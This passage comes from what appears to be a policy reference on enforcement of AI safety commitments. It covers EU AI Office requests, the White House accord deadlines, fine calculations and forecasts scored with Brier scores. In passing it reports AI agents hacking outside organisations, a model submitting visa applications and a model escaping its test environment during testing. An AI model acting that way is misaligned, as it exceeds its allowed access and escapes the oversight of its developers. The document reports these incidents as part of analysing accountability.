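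The Commission has begun to use its new powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the AI Office had sent companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

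Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The scope of the exemption matters for forecasts because a broad one would leave much of what companies do before release outside the EU's reach.

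### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord contained four commitments but gave no dates.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. The official statement lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026:

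- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

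These promises are much easier to check than the White House commitments of 2023, none of which had a deadline. They also require less, since a company could meet all three December deadlines without changing how it trains or releases a model.

The administration can still put pressure on companies without fining them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October it told AI developers to report rogue behaviour by their models. The task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering whether to give the accord legal force. The carmakers faced a similar threat of legislation and still missed their target, but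 the accord commits companies to far less and lists each company's duties separately.

### What the penalties change

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest EU fine would be 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which the company earns in about eleven days. That is 1,500 times New York's largest fine for a first violation, $1 million, which the company earns in about ten minutes.

In the earlier formula, a company complies if the expected cost of a breach exceeds the net cost of keeping the commitment. Suppose, leaving reputation aside for now, that authorities detect half of all breaches and always impose the maximum fine. The company must file an incident report, which costs $200,000 in staff time and legal advice, and delay a model until its safeguards are ready, which costs $100 million.

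| Duty | Net cost of complying | Expected fine in New York | Expected fine in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| File an incident report | $0.2 million | $0.5 million, so it complies | $750 million, so it complies |
| Delay a model | $100 million | $0.5 million, so it does not comply | $750 million, so it complies |

New York's fine is enough to make the company file a report but has almost no effect on whether it carries out the delay. Even for ten violations, the fines would total at most $28 million. New York's law would make the company delay only if a detected breach also cost it at least $199 million in lost reputation or business.

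The EU's maximum fine would secure the delay even if the chance of detection were only 7%, but authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the chance of detection were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, or about 13% of the maximum, to secure the delay. The Commission has not yet fined an AI developer under these powers, so nobody knows whether it would impose a fine that large. There is some reason to doubt it, since the Commission was slow to use its power to seek fines from member states.

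The state fines also apply only to promises still in force, so a company can avoid them by removing a promise to pause from its framework before it goes ahead.

### Five features that predict implementation

Research on EU member states and companies' own records suggest five features to look for in a new commitment. The grades below reflect how consistent the evidence is and how directly it applies to companies.

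| Feature | Evidence | Main reasons for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Low misfit | Strong | It helped in both case studies and statistical studies of directives. Governments also followed easy economic recommendations more than hard ones, and AI companies reported their models' abilities more often than their risks. |
| A dated and countable task | Mixed | States settle cases over missed deadlines earlier than other cases, but those breaches are also easier to fix. xAI missed a deadline it had set itself. |
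| Outside verification | Mixed | Platforms removed far more hate speech after outsiders began testing them, but then reviewed reports more slowly although the tests continued. |
| Few people able to block it | Mixed | Having fewer veto players usually helps states, but the effect is often small, and researchers have hardly tested it on companies. |
| A penalty or a comply-or-explain duty | Mixed for penalties, weak for comply-or-explain | Carmakers cut laboratory emissions faster once fines applied, but emissions on the road much less. Germany followed all four guidelines that it had to follow or explain, which is a very small sample. |

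Adding these features up into a score would be a mistake, because no study shows how much weight each deserves. A commitment with four of the features can still fail if the one it lacks is low misfit. Having few people who can block a decision weakens a promise to halt a model, because a release then needs fewer approvals.

The next table applies the checklist to four commitments.

| Feature | Naming a safety team | Hiring an auditor | Reporting incidents on time | Halting a model |
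|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low misfit | Yes | Partly | Mostly, because the legal definition is narrow | No |
| Dated and countable | Yes | Yes for hiring, no for finishing | Yes | No |
| Outside verification | Partly | Yes, if the findings are public | Little | Little |
| Few people able to block it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Depends on how many can block a release |
| Penalty or duty to explain | No | Not before the Illinois audits in 2028 | Yes | Only while the promise stays in the framework |

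### Four forecasts

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgement as of 6 December 2026, not the output of a statistical model. The figures for a safety team, an auditor and a halt apply to each of the six companies that signed the accord, and those for incident reports apply to each company that registers in New York.

| Commitment | Level | What counts as fulfilment | Probability |
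|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Publication | By 31 December 2026, the company publicly names the team or its head | 80–90% |
| Safety team | Practice | By 31 December 2027, a public document shows that the team reviewed a frontier model before release | 55–75% |
| Auditor | Publication | By 31 December 2026, the company or the auditor publicly confirms the hiring and names the auditor | 45–65% |
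| Auditor | Practice | By 31 December 2027, the auditor has finished an audit and at least a summary of its findings is public | 25–45% |
| Incident reports | Publication | On 31 January 2027, the company's published framework explains how it identifies and responds to critical incidents | 90–97% |
| Incident reports | Practice | If a reportable incident from 2027 becomes public by the end of 2028, the company reported it within the legal time limit | 55–75% |
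| Halting a model | Publication | On 31 December 2027, the framework promises a halt if safeguards are missing, with no exception for what competitors do | 10–20% |
| Halting a model | Practice | If the company announces in 2027 that a model has crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, it stops training or withholds the model for at least 30 days | 30–50% |

Naming a team is the easiest of the four commitments because a company can designate people it already employs. An existing team counts if the company identifies it as the one responsible under the accord. The main risk to this forecast is that a company names its team to the White House but not publicly. The estimate is higher than the 60% of Seoul signatories that have published a framework, because all six companies build or support frontier models and the administration is following up in person. The practice forecast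 is lower because a team can exist without having any influence over a release.

Hiring an auditor requires a contract, and the companies had only four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. Some will probably hire one on time without naming the firm, which would satisfy the White House but not the test in the table. The test requires the name because outsiders cannot judge an auditor's independence without knowing who it is. Anthropic has an advantage because it has already agreed to an assessment by METR.

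Whether companies will complete an audit is harder to predict. The accord sets no date for one, and auditors may depend on the company for access and payment. Signatories to the disinformation code missed their deadline for publishing indicators, and nobody penalised them. The best reason to expect some results in 2027 is that Illinois law will soon require audits, and companies may want a trial run first.

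Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the companies it covers to describe how they handle incidents, so the publication forecast is close to certain. The practice forecast covers only incidents that meet the legal definition and become public, and it is void if there are none. A company could also report on time but be slow to notice what happened. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and New York's 72-hour reporting period would not have begun until OpenAI had reason to suspect a critical incident.

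Secrecy makes this forecast hard to check. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals in yearly reports, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that the legal definition of an incident excluded what happened. Lawsuits, leaks and the companies' own disclosures will probably provide better evidence about individual cases.

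A firm promise to halt is unlikely because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their earlier ones. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of the four companies would not commit to automatically blocking the release of a model that had not passed an independent safety test, according to a Taiwanese news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. A June 2026 federal order created a voluntary review of new models but gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

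The practice forecast for halting is higher than the publication forecast because companies have recently paused more readily than they have promised to. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused a model that had escaped from its test environment. Neither case would count unless the company linked it to a threshold in its framework. A company that announces it has crossed such a threshold has probably also decided how to respond, which raises the chance of a halt. A company that intends to continue can redefine the threshold or avoid declaring it crossed, so there may be no case to score.

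### Marking the forecasts

Meteorologists have long judged probability forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. For a range such as 80–90%, p is the midpoint.

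Suppose five of the six companies name a safety team by the deadline. A forecast of 85% scores (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 for each of the five and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 for the sixth, an average of 0.139. Someone who relied on the Seoul record and forecast 60% for every company would score 0.193, and someone certain that all six would comply would score 0.167. Lower scores are better, so the 85% forecast would have been the best of the three.

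The score needs a benchmark of this kind because some events are easy to predict. A forecast of 94% for a document the law already requires will probably score very well without showing any skill. Anyone marking these forecasts should score each row of the table separately and leave out rows whose conditions never arise.

Six companies also provide less evidence than six independent tests. If the White House postponed its deadline, several companies would probably miss the original date, and an 85% forecast could score badly because of that single decision. The marker should count this as a failure, since the test depends on the original date, but not as six separate errors of judgement.
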